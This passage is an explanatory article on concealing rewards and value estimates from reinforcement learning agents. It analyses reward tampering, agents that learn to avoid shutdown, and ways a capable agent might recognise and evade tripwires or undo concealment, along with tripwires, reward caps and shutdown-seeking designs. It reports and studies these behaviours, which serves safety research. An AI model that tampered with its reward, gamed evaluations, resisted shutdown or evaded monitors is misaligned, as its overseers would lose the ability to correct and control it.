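# Concealing rewards and value estimates from reinforcement learning agents to preserve control

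## How a learning agent uses its reward and value estimates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward it receives after each action. The agent's learning rule adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Many agents also keep value estimates, which are running forecasts of future reward. Two kinds of safeguard act on these quantities. Reward concealment keeps the agent from observing its reward, the size of the reward, or how the reward comes about. A value limit is a preset bound on a value estimate, and when the estimate crosses it, the agent stops, hands over control or alerts a human. Whether either safeguard can work depends on where the reward and value estimates enter the agent's computations, which varies between designs.

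### States, returns and the Q-learning update

This example is adapted, with different numbers, from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). A warehouse robot is in one of two states, the hall or the yard. In the hall, it can sort boxes, which earns a reward of 0.4 and leaves it in the hall, or go out to the yard, which earns nothing. In the yard, its only action is to carry a box into the hall, which earns 1. This is a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state, for example "always sort".

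The agent tries to maximise the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, sorting forever is worth 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4. Starting in the hall, repeatedly going outside and carrying a box in is worth about 4.74, so it is the better policy even though its first step earns no reward.

The robot has to discover this. In Q-learning it keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The entry is its value estimate: the total discounted reward it expects if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each step it revises the entry it has just used:

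new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × best Q in the next state ]

Here α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, and the part in square brackets is the target. Suppose the robot's value estimates are 4 for sorting and 2 for carrying, and its learning rate is 0.5. It carries a box in and receives a reward of 1. The best value in the next state, the hall, is 4, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The new value for carrying is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4.6 = 3.3.

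Four more updates of this kind bring the entry for carrying to about 4.52. The target for going outside is then 0.9 × 4.52, or 4.07, which is higher than the value of sorting, so the robot's preference in the hall begins to shift toward going outside. The robot must sometimes try actions that look inferior to get this far, so a Q-learner usually picks the highest-valued action but occasionally picks a random one. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and its learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule, its table converges to the true optimal values.

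### Tampering with the reward, and resisting the off switch

Reward tampering, also called wireheading, means changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward an agent observes from the reward its designers intended, and describes a grid world where the two differ. The agent can push diamonds and rocks into a goal area, and the user wants only diamonds. Two parameters, one for diamonds and one for rocks, set what each object earns. They sit on floor tiles and flip between −1 and +1 whenever the agent steps on them. Visiting the user sets them correctly, to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. A standard optimal agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it observes a reward of 3 per step,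 while the intended reward is −1. In a second grid world, the agent corrupts the reward function's input instead of the function itself, in effect by taping pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. Exploiting a reward that was wrong from the start does not count as tampering in this sense. An example is the boat-racing agent mentioned in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), which went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of winning.

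The other problem is that an agent can learn to resist being switched off. An interruption is a temporary override or halt of the agent by a human or a safety system. Termination ends the run for good, and no reward follows it. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, it rains half the time, and when it rains a human shuts the robot down in the yard and carries it indoors. Half of its trips then earn nothing. With the numbers used here, the value of the outdoor policy falls from 4.74 to 2.37, well below the 4 for sorting, and the robot learns to stay in. It can learn this without any concept of a human or a shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong point out that a robot able to disable the button could learn to do so for the same reason. Termination lowers the value estimate more than an interruption does, because it removes the whole future term from the target. If carrying the box had ended the run in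 the worked step above, the target would have been 1 instead of 4.6, and the new value 1.5 instead of 3.3.

These incentives depend on details of the design and are easy to overstate. Everitt, Lea and Hutter write that agents may resist shutdown by default, since an agent that keeps running collects more of whatever it pursues. But they also note that a Q-learner behaves as if it will always act optimally in future, so it ignores the possibility that someone will change its policy. The robot in the rain learned to avoid interruption because the interruption appeared in its data as a lower reward, as though it were part of the task. The sign of the reward also matters. In one formal model that the review covers, the end of the run counts as a reward of 0, so an agent whose rewards are all negative would prefer to be switched off.

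### Four senses of perceiving a reward

An agent can "perceive" its reward in four senses: its learning rule uses the reward, it receives the reward as an observation, its world model predicts the reward, or it knows what causes the reward. A design meant to keep an agent from perceiving its reward can block one of these without blocking the others.

Every reinforcement learner perceives its reward in the sense that its learning rule uses it. The Q-learning update needs the reward r even if no other part of the agent has access to it. This is enough for an agent to learn to tamper with its reward. Suppose the warehouse counts boxes with a mechanical counter, and the robot accidentally bumps the counter and registers a box. The update raises the value of bumping the counter just as it would raise the value of a real delivery. Everitt and colleagues cite a biological case, the 1954 experiments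 in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate it and neglected food and sleep. The rats did not need to understand the electrodes to learn this. Blocking the learning rule's access to the reward would prevent such learning, but it would also prevent the agent from learning its task from the reward, so most concealment designs leave this channel open and work on the other channels.

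Accounts of reinforcement learning differ on whether the reward is also part of what the agent observes before it chooses its next action. In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, the agent observes both the state and the reward at each step. In diagrams by Everitt and colleagues, an agent that already knows the reward function chooses based on the state alone, while an agent that does not know it also sees its past rewards, because they are evidence about the function. Orseau and Armstrong define the reward as a function of the observation. Blanking out a reward display achieves little in that setting, because an agent that knows the function and can see the boxes can calculate the reward itself.

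Separating what the agent sees from what the reward function sees can strengthen the agent's incentive to tamper with the reward function's input. When both rely on the same camera, an agent that tapes a fake diamond over the lens also blocks its own view, which it may need to act effectively. Everitt and colleagues observe that this drawback disappears when the two use different observations, so the net incentive to tamper is stronger. A designer who hides the reward sensor's feed from the agent without keeping the agent away from the sensor may therefore make the problem worse.

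An agent that plans perceives its reward in a third sense, by predicting it with a world model. In the standard planning algorithm, as Everitt and colleagues write it, the agent uses a predictive model to forecast the rewards that would follow from each candidate policy, adds them up, and follows the policy with the highest total. The agent doesn't need to observe its current reward to do this, so a robot that learned last month that delivering a box earns 1 will keep predicting 1 after someone disconnects its reward display.

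But prediction need not lead to tampering, and the remedies that Everitt and colleagues favour do not hide anything. In one, the agent predicts future states rather than future rewards and scores them with its current reward function, so by its current standard it gains nothing from rewriting the function. One version of this agent plans as if the function will never change. In the grid world, it steps on neither parameter tile, lets the user correct the initial function (which wrongly rewarded rocks), and gathers diamonds as intended. Another version foresees how a corrected function would change its later actions, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The first version's good result depends on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Both versions have the same access to the reward function, so the difference in their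 behaviour comes from how they plan.

Finally, an agent may know what causes its reward. It may know, for example, that a counter by the door registers boxes, that a program on a nearby computer turns the count into a number, and that a person can edit the program. An agent could learn this from a manual without ever having received a reward. A deliberate attack on the reward process draws on this knowledge, and hiding the number does not remove it. An agent without this knowledge can still stumble on the counter, as the bumping robot did.

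### Where the value estimates sit

A Q-learner chooses actions by comparing its values, so a designer cannot stop it from using them. If the entries for the hall are 4 for sorting and 4.07 for going outside, the agent goes outside because that value is higher. The designer can still keep the values out of the agent's observations by leaving them out of the state description and any record the agent can consult. The component that picks the action needs only the order of the values to find the highest. The learning rule also needs their sizes, because whether going outside beats sorting depends on 0.9 times a value from another state.

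Hiding the reward but leaving the values visible would conceal very little. Once the table has converged, the value of carrying a box in is 5.263 and the best value in the hall is 4.737. Subtracting 4.737 times the discount factor, 0.9, from 5.263 gives 1, the reward for carrying. The table, the discount factor and knowledge of which state comes next are enough to recover every reward this way. A single update also reveals the reward if the learning rate is also known.

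In policy-gradient methods, the agent holds a policy that turns a state directly into action probabilities, and a separate training procedure makes an action more likely when it led to a better return than usual. Suppose the robot in the hall has a numerical preference of 0 for each action, and so picks either with probability one half. It goes outside and collects a return of 4.7, where the average has been 4.2. A standard rule with a step size of 1 multiplies the surplus of 0.5 by one minus the probability of the chosen action, also 0.5, to get a change of 0.25. It raises the preference for going outside to 0.25 and lowers the preference for sorting to −0.25, so the probability of going outside rises to about 62 percent. These preferences are not estimates of reward, since adding 1,000 to both would not change the robot's behaviour.

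A policy of this kind never needs the reward as an input, during training or after it. Keeping the agent from observing its reward therefore takes almost no extra work, provided that nobody adds the reward to its inputs and that it cannot be inferred from the state. The reward still shapes the policy. If bumping the counter earned reward during training, the trained robot will bump the counter, whether or not it represents why. Many policy-gradient agents also train a critic, which estimates values and makes learning more stable. The policy can choose actions without access to the critic's estimates, whereas a Q-learner needs its value estimates to choose actions.

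### Concealment and value limits

Concealment takes information away from the agent, whereas a value limit leaves the agent's information unchanged and adds an external monitor that reads its value estimates. A system can use either method without the other. A value limit requires an agent that computes value estimates, such as a Q-learner or an agent with a critic, so it cannot be applied to an agent that has only a policy.

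In the warehouse, concealment might mean screening the box counter from the robot's camera. That would hinder a robot that looks for ways to influence the counter, but not one that has already bumped into it and learned from the result. A value limit might halt the robot whenever any entry in its table exceeds 6. A limit of 5 would be too low, because the value of carrying reaches 5.26 when the robot works as intended. Pressing the counter at every step, for a reward of 1 each time, is worth 10, so the robot's estimate must pass 6 before it has fully learned to do this.

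However, the Q-learner crosses late. Its estimate for pressing starts at 0 and, with a learning rate of 0.5, passes 6 only on the ninth press. A planner that had worked out the trick in advance would have an estimate of 10 before it touched the counter, so the monitor could stop it in time.

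## Proposals to hide or cap the reward, and the objections to them

### Eurisko and the inaccessible reward function

The idea of putting an agent's reward out of its reach goes back at least to Eurisko, a program that Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko searched for interesting discoveries in many fields and could rewrite its own heuristics and goals. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) describes two failures that resulted. When Lenat left the program running overnight, he often found it idle in the morning. It had changed its rules of judgement to value making no errors as much as making productive discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. In the second failure, a rule arose whose only action was to find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. Eurisko rated rules by how often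 they contributed to a good outcome, so this rule earned a very high rating.

Lenat's remedy was to separate the code for the reward function from the code that Eurisko could modify. This protects the function from editing but does not conceal it. It addresses the overnight failure better than it addresses the parasitic rule, which falsified the records used by the rating method without changing the method itself. Separating the code stops such a rule only if Eurisko cannot modify the records either.

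Yampolskiy generalises the remedy into an "inaccessible reward function", which designers may hide, encrypt or hardwire. Hiding and encryption stop the agent from reading the function. Hardwiring stops the agent from changing it, though the agent may still be able to read it. He expects the approach to work for early systems and for any below human level, but to backfire for superintelligent ones.

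His precedent is that people and higher animals have no direct access to the neurons and genes that determine what they find rewarding. But he also counts nicotine, alcohol and heroin as forms of wireheading. Someone who takes heroin has found an input that their reward function scores highly, without reading or rewriting the function. So the precedent supports only the narrower claim that inaccessibility protects the function but not its inputs.

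### Lost capability, broken protection and pressure on designers

One of Yampolskiy's three objections to hiding the reward function from superintelligent systems is that an agent without access to it may be less capable than an unrestricted one. How much less capable depends on how the agent would have used that access. A policy-gradient agent loses nothing, since its policy never takes the reward as an input, but a planner loses a lot if it can no longer predict how much reward its plans will produce.

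*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an intermediate case, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes but is evaluated on all of them. An agent that ignores the episodes without a visible reward will generally learn very slowly, so the challenge is to learn from them too, for instance by training a model to predict the missing rewards.

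That remedy undoes some of the concealment. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose real reward is a detailed human evaluation. It might learn that asking "is the room clean?" gives a good approximation, and later that checking for visible dirt is cheaper still. A robot that does this well has worked out a good deal about what produces its reward, which is exactly what a concealment design is supposed to withhold. (Their aim was cheaper supervision rather than secrecy, and they see an advantage here: a robot that needs honest cheap feedback has less reason to hide a mess under the rug.)

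Yampolskiy also argues that a superintelligent system would probably hack whatever protects the reward function, or reach it through a third party. The argument is strong if one grants the premise, but it applies equally to sandboxes, off switches and monitors of value estimates. It therefore supports using more than one barrier, but not choosing another barrier over concealment. The argument also doesn't require superintelligence, only an agent that is better at finding gaps than its designers were at closing them. Amodei and colleagues recommend formal verification, testing and a sandbox that isolates the agent from its reward signal, though they concede that this will not catch every bug. Concealment does have a weakness of its own. Designers can repair a sandbox after a breach, but once an agent has learned what was hidden, they can restore secrecy only by changing the reward function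 or erasing what the agent has learned.

The remaining objection is that a system which realises its designers have deliberately limited its access may try to influence them by any means necessary. This seems the weakest of the three as an argument against concealment in particular. The agent would need to model its designers, infer that they are withholding something, and expect to benefit from having it. A small table of Q-values can't do any of this. Concealment would give a more capable agent another reason to put pressure on people, but it would have reasons to do so even if nothing were hidden. Yampolskiy himself describes machines that subdue or kill people to secure the reward channel, and machines that manipulate their owners into rewarding them more.

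Yampolskiy considers softer versions no better. Designers could let the agent edit its reward function and then reset the function after a short time, but the agent could make one temporary edit after another. They could give the agent a "revulsion" at editing the function, but this has much the same shortcomings as making the function inaccessible. They could also use Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference, which adjusts the reward so that the agent neither gains nor loses from a given event, such as a change to its own goals. Yampolskiy thinks an agent could get around this by acting indirectly or through third parties.

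A rival view is that the agent should understand its reward better. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Omohundro, a theorist of self-improving AI. A chess machine has the goal of winning as many games as possible and keeps a count of its wins in memory. If it represents "games" and "winning" correctly, it can work out that raising the counter wins no games, and it will resist any such change. Hiding what the counter stands for would weaken the understanding that leads the machine to resist.

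Yampolskiy objects that an agent that predicts the consequences of modifying itself with 99 percent accuracy is still wrong once in a hundred times, and that a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions per second. This overstates the risk, because few of those decisions would be about self-modification. But he also makes the simpler point that present reinforcement learners do wirehead, because they maximize the reward signal and not what it stands for. The chess machine is a different kind of agent, and the case for hiding the reward is weaker for it than for a Q-learner.

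### Blinding the agent to its reward process

Amodei and colleagues suggest a more thorough kind of concealment, adversarial blinding, which limits what the agent can represent and not just which files it can open. In a typical version, a second model predicts the hidden variable from the agent's internal representation, and training alters the representation until the predictions are no better than chance. The representation and the variable then share no mutual information, so knowing the representation reveals nothing about the variable. A weaker version only penalises mutual information. If the hidden variable is how the reward is generated, the agent should find the reward difficult to hack.

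Suppose the designer blinds the warehouse robot to the count of deliveries. The count goes up whenever a box comes in, so any part of the robot's representation that tracks deliveries also carries information about the count. If training removes all of this information, the robot can't tell whether it has delivered anything. It would be better to hide something narrower from the robot, such as the counter's location. Even then, the robot could learn by accident that bumping into things near the door increases its reward.

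### Cryptographic reward tokens

A designer can also keep future rewards secret until the agent has earned them. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI whose final goal is to receive cryptographic reward tokens. According to a chapter summary published by IEET, an institute for technology ethics, the tokens are sequences of numbers that work as keys to ciphers. The designers create them before they build the AI, store them somewhere secure, and destroy them if the AI tries to take them. An AI might write a large number into its own memory, but it can't practically guess a long key. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 13* lists the scheme as a way to make wireheading impossible.

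Bostrom adds a bounded utility function. The first token gives the AI 99 percent of its maximum possible utility, the next gives 99 percent of what remains, and so on. He argues that the AI will always cooperate if it believes that defecting carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next token and that cooperating brings the risk below 1 percent.

The numbers are correct only under a particular reading. If the maximum total is 1, the next token is worth 0.99 and all later tokens together are worth 0.01. Defecting lowers the chance of getting the next token by more than one percentage point, an expected loss of more than 0.0099. To offset that loss, defecting would have to raise the chance of getting the later tokens by over 99 percentage points, so it tempts only an AI that otherwise expects almost none of them. After each token, the next one is again worth 99% of the remaining total.

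But this assumes that a forfeited token's share of the utility is gone for good. If the next token could take its place, losing one would only delay the AI's utility, and the deterrent would have to come from steep discounting of the future, which Bostrom also asks for. The incentive also weakens quickly, because after three tokens only a millionth of the utility is left, and anything else the AI valued even slightly would outweigh it.

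According to IEET, Bostrom himself worries that the AI may come to distrust the people who administer the tokens, or fear that they will become incapacitated or lose power, and take dangerous precautions. He also doubts that people could tell whether the AI's work was good for them, and mentions more esoteric problems, such as an AI that suspects it is in a simulation.

A more basic difficulty is that the scheme suits an AI that values the tokens themselves, whereas a reinforcement learner such as a Q-learner learns from a number. Some program therefore has to check each token and turn it into a reward, and an agent that can tamper with this program does not need the tokens.

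### Reward capping

Bostrom's bound means that no plan can be worth more than a fixed amount. Amodei and colleagues suggest a similar cap on the maximum reward for reinforcement learners, meant to prevent strategies with a small chance of an extreme payoff. The cap would also remove the motive in one of Yampolskiy's scenarios, where a machine converts the matter of the universe into memory to store an ever larger reward.

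Suppose a designer caps the total reward for a plan at 5, and the agent can choose among these plans:

| Plan | Expected reward, no cap | Expected reward, cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest honest plan: 5 for certain | 5 | 5 |
| Ambitious honest plan: 12 for certain | 12 | 5 |
| Unreliable honest plan: 5 nine times in ten, otherwise 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Long shot: 10,000 once in a thousand times, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0.005 |
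| Tampering: 1,000 for certain | 1,000 | 5 |

The cap's main purpose is to deter the agent from taking the long shot, which beats the modest plan without a cap but is nearly worthless with one. The cap also reduces the agent's capability, because the ambitious plan now looks no better than the modest one. The agent has no reason to do the extra work, and it would avoid the ambitious plan if that plan carried any risk of failure.

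A cap removes almost all of the advantage of tampering, but the agent still does better by tampering whenever the honest plan is unreliable, because a certain reward of 5 is worth more than a 90% chance of 5. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation using the example of a cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing any dirt. A cap doesn't prevent this, because the robot doesn't need an unusually high reward.

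They also note that designers might have to cap the total reward rather than the reward per step. For example, the warehouse robot earns 1 for a delivery and 1 for a press of the counter, so capping each step at 1 changes nothing, and pressing at every step is still worth 10, compared with 4.74 for making deliveries. A cap of 5 on the discounted total lowers the value of pressing to 5, which is still slightly more than making deliveries is worth.

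Capping the total reward also conflicts with concealing it. The value of the next box depends on how much of the allowance the robot has already used. A Q-learner can generally learn this value correctly only if its state description includes the running total, which shows the robot its accumulated reward.

Designers can bound the goal instead of the reward. *Chaining the evil genie*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, imagines an AI with access to a paperclip factory and the goal "build exactly 1 paperclip". Even if the AI could subjugate humanity, it would have little reason to, because it already has the machine it needs. The usual reply is that an agent with a bounded goal can still try to become more certain that it has reached the goal, and some ways of doing so are drastic. This is the same gap as the one between 4.5 and 5 in the table. How much it matters depends on how close to certainty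 the agent can get by simply doing the task as intended.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* takes a related approach to AI systems that game their evaluations. Its central case is an AI that largely wants to help and can't yet plausibly disempower its developers, but does sloppy safety work because it is driven to score well. If the developers satisfied that drive, the AI might put its effort into the work. The post treats this as a fallback and preventing such motivations as the main defence.

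### Binary rewards

A stricter version of the cap makes the agent care about only two reward values. It counts a reward of 1 as 1 and treats every other number as 0, so writing a million into its reward register gains it nothing. The rule has to be part of how the agent makes decisions, because an agent that controls its reward could overwrite a rule that merely filtered the reward. It isn't obvious how to build an agent like this. If someone did, it would have no incentive to seize control of its reward as long as

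P(reward = 1 | takeover) < P(reward = 1 | no takeover)

Overseers can try to keep this true by punishing takeovers with a reward of 0 and by not punishing honest agents by mistake, but these two aims conflict. Suppose the overseers catch 95 percent of takeovers and wrongly accuse an honest agent 3 percent of the time, and that honest work otherwise succeeds 80 percent of the time. A takeover then has a 5 percent chance of earning a reward of 1, and honest work has a 77.6 percent chance. To punish fewer honest agents, the overseers might roll a die after each accusation and punish only on a six. The chance for honest work then rises to 79.6 percent, but the chance for a takeover rises to about 84 percent, which makes takeover the better choice for the agent.

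Overseers would also have to automate detection, because a fast system might take over its reward process in milliseconds. A capable agent could then look for ways to fool the detector. Running the agent under fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, might make takeover harder. But it would also make detection harder, because overseers would have to decrypt the agent's computations before inspecting them. Binary rewards remove the prospect of an astronomically large reward but don't make takeover easier to detect.

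### Tripwires

Amodei and colleagues propose a tripwire for this detection problem. Designers deliberately leave some plausible vulnerabilities that an agent could exploit but shouldn't, and monitor them. If the agent exploits one, the monitor alerts the designers and stops the agent immediately. In the warehouse, the vulnerability might be a second, unguarded counter in a corner. They say tripwires may reduce the risk of reward hacking, or at least help diagnose it, but don't claim that tripwires solve it.

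Bostrom's tripwires cover more than a value limit does. IEET describes three kinds. Behavioural tripwires detect attempts to break out of confinement, ability tripwires shut the project down when tests find new or fast-growing skills, and content tripwires monitor the AI's internal processing for suspicious changes. A value limit is closest to a content tripwire because the monitor reads a number inside the agent, although Bostrom's example is detecting a change in how the AI represents its final values.

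Amodei and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a decoy and leave it alone while doing less obvious harm elsewhere. So the tripwire needs to be concealed too, and *Superintelligence 13* defines tripwires as tests that the system does not know about. A value limit is less vulnerable to this problem, at least with a simple learner, because a Q-learner can't choose to have a low estimate for an action that has yielded high rewards.

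In the comments on *Superintelligence 13*, one reader suggests something close to a value limit. The AI would be programmed to halt and await instructions once it is 99.95 percent sure that it has improved its objective by at least 1 percent, so that people can check each small step. Another reader replies that the small step has to be the goal itself, because if the AI's actual goal is to improve the objective as far as possible, the halt is an obstacle that a powerful enough system would find a way past.

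Even then, a harmless strategy might work up to a certain level of performance, and a harmful one might work better beyond it. The AI would pass every check until it switched to the harmful strategy between two checks. Limits on value estimates have the same weakness, because the size of an estimate does not reveal the plan behind it.

Developers are a weak point as well. Bostrom expects them to grow impatient with tripwires that keep interrupting their work. *Superintelligence 13* adds that confinement and tripwires seem mainly to delay the problem, because a less careful developer can overtake a careful one with an unconstrained system.

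### Making shutdown the reward

No published proposal appears to combine concealment with a value limit for a Q-learner. The closest proposals make shutdown rewarding but hide neither the reward nor the value estimates.

markacochran, in *Reward Fuse*, a short LessWrong post, sketches a system in which a tripwire detects a malignant state and the reward then switches, so that shutting down becomes the most rewarding action. The agent should then pursue shutdown and not resist it. markacochran explicitly leaves open how to detect malignancy and how to secure the tripwire.

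The size of the shutdown reward is also hard to choose. Suppose pressing the counter earns the warehouse robot 1 and triggers the switch, after which shutdown gives a reward of 20. The target for pressing the counter is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, compared with 4.74 for honest work, so a Q-learner would learn to misbehave to be shut down. If shutdown gives 3 instead, and everything else after the switch gives nothing, the target is 3.7 and the robot prefers to work. But setting off the tripwire then leaves the robot worse off than working, and an agent that could press the counter undetected would still get the full 10.

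*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building an agent whose goal is to be shut down, with barriers that people remove once it has completed tasks for them. Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to specify than most goals, and that an agent with access to its own off-button would press it instead of gathering resources. The agent's attempts to shut itself down also work as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities.

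*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this idea in the most detail. It proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of being useful. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, with a simple shutdown button between them. The designers deliberately make the inner sandbox weak, so that any capability that would worry them also lets the AI reach the button quickly. For example, they might set up a public website where a single visit shuts the AI down. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could achieve its primary goal at once. An AI without dangerous capabilities can't reach the button, so its best option is to do the useful work.

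Unlike a concealment scheme, the design requires its designers to tell the AI about the button and the website. Conitzer calls it a tripwire that the AI wants to trigger, which avoids the problem of an agent recognising the trap and evading it. The design also doesn't depend on reading value estimates, so it could apply to systems that have none.

Conitzer acknowledges several ways this could go wrong. The AI might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. Earlier training to complete every objective might lead it to postpone the shutdown until it has finished its secondary task. The designers might overlook a dangerous capability and make the inner sandbox too strong. When an AI shuts itself down, the designers might strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the AI back on, which would defeat the purpose of the safeguard.

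## What theory says about agents that do not know their reward

Proposals to hide the reward assume an agent that doesn't know its reward has less reason to tamper with it or to resist human control. Whether this is true depends on what the agent doesn't know. A warehouse robot might know that each delivery earns a reward of 1 but never see the rewards it has received. Or it might not know the reward function, and so be unsure whether its designers want deliveries. Hiding the rewards received does little to reduce the incentive to tamper. Uncertainty about the reward function can give an agent a reason to accept human control, but only under conditions that are easy to violate.

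### Hiding the reward received

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyse tampering. These diagrams represent a decision problem by using arrows to connect nodes that stand for the agent's actions, its rewards and the relevant parts of the world. Most arrows show what can affect what, but an arrow into an action shows what the agent can observe when choosing it.

The diagrams help identify instrumental goals, which are things an agent has reason to bring about because they lead to more reward. An agent can have an instrumental goal to change something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to one of its rewards. The program that computes the reward lies on such a path, because an action can change the program, which then changes the reward. A path shows only that an instrumental goal is possible. For example, if the program already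 gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing it.

In a causal diagram, hiding the reward from the agent removes any arrow from a reward to a later action. The agent may still have an incentive to tamper with the program that computes its reward, because its actions can affect the reward through that program without using such an arrow.

Suppose the warehouse robot plans ahead, has ten steps left and values them all equally. Honest work earns 0.4 per step, or 4 in total. The robot finds two switches connected to its reward program. One fixes the reward at 1 per step and the other fixes it at 0, but the robot doesn't know which is which, and a cover hides its reward display. If it flips a switch at random, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, more than the 4 from honest work. It will never find out whether it guessed correctly, but this doesn't matter to an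 agent that maximises the reward itself.

The robot can do better by spending the first step removing the cover. If the display then shows which switch to flip, the robot earns 1 on each of the nine remaining steps. This raises its expected total from 5 to 9, so it has a reason to undo the concealment. If honest work earned 0.6 per step, or 6 in total, the robot would prefer it to flipping a switch blindly. Concealment would then prevent tampering, but only if the robot couldn't remove the cover.

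The diagrams also explain why the robot would uncover the display but not falsify it. The display affects the reward only through the robot's later actions. Everitt and colleagues show that the only instrumental goal an agent can have for such a variable is to make it more informative.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites a stronger result from 2022 that an agent's best strategy for maximising reward is to tamper with the reward and then preserve itself, if this is feasible. Most present agents can do neither, so the result does not apply to them. But hiding the reward from an agent does not make tampering infeasible if the agent can still reach the controls that set it.

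### Designs that remove the incentive to tamper

Everitt and colleagues prefer to change what the agent maximises. They compare several designs in the rocks-and-diamonds grid world, where visiting the user corrects the reward function.

| Design | What the agent maximises | What it does in the grid world | Incentive that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | The reward it will receive | Makes both objects valuable and collects everything | Tampering with the reward function |
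| Current-function agent that foresees changes | Future states, as scored by its present function | Avoids the user and leaves the function alone | Preserving the function |
| Current-function agent that ignores changes | The same, planned as if the function will never change | Neither avoids the user nor alters the function | None that involves the function |
| Direct learner | The intended reward, inferred from what the user provides | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds | Getting more information from the user |
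| Counterfactual agent | The reward function that would exist if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds, and collects them | Getting more information about that function |

Hiding the reward function from either current-function agent would disable the safeguard, because the agent needs the function to score possible futures. The safeguard may also fail if the function affects the world other than through the agent's actions. For instance, if other people could inspect the function, the agent might have an incentive to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

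Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to its reward function, while some variants of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may take them into account. An agent that ignores these changes pursues only its present objective, so it may act in ways that leave it unable to achieve the next one.

The direct learner is the agent that truly doesn't know its reward function. It can't tamper with the intended reward, which exists only as a fact about what the user wants, and it has no incentive to corrupt its evidence about that fact. But it may seek more evidence than the user is willing to give, and Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user. It also depends on a rule its designers wrote for how the user's behaviour reflects the user's wishes, and it can't check this rule against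 data because it never observes the intended reward.

The counterfactual agent avoids that problem if it can learn how the user updates the reward function and predict what the user would have done under the safe policy. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

These designs protect the function but not its inputs. A self-driving car might stop driving if it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward function that rewards only that policy, but a designer who could write such a function could usually program the policy directly.

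Everitt and colleagues also consider a belief-based reward, an idea from Bill Hibbard, in which the reward function takes the agent's beliefs about the world as input. If a car's beliefs include that its GPS is wrong and that it hasn't arrived, the reward function can withhold the reward. This works only if the function interprets those beliefs correctly. Concealment, by contrast, makes the reward process harder for the agent to see.

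Like Yampolskiy, Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely. Their own designs depend on the assumptions behind the diagrams, but not on the agent being weak. The results are about incentives, and they leave building and testing practical algorithms to later work.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies how uncertainty about the reward function affects whether a robot lets a human switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how much the human would value a certain action. It can take the action immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

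Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. The human knows the true value and always chooses correctly.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.
- Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the human vetoes the action when it would do harm.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.

The robot therefore gains 3 by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

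The benefit comes from what the human's decision reveals about the action. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it knew that function to be the average of those it considers possible. In the example, it would treat the action as worth 4 and take it. So hiding the reward function makes an agent defer to people only if the agent also expects to learn something useful from them.

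The incentive to wait weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, so the robot waits only if the human is wrong less than 30 percent of the time. If the robot were 99 percent sure that the action was good, it would wait only if the human was wrong less than 1 percent of the time. In this simple case, the robot waits exactly when the human makes fewer mistakes than the robot would make acting alone. A robot that is certain about the action won't wait for a human who sometimes misjudges it.

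Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution:

incentive to wait = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

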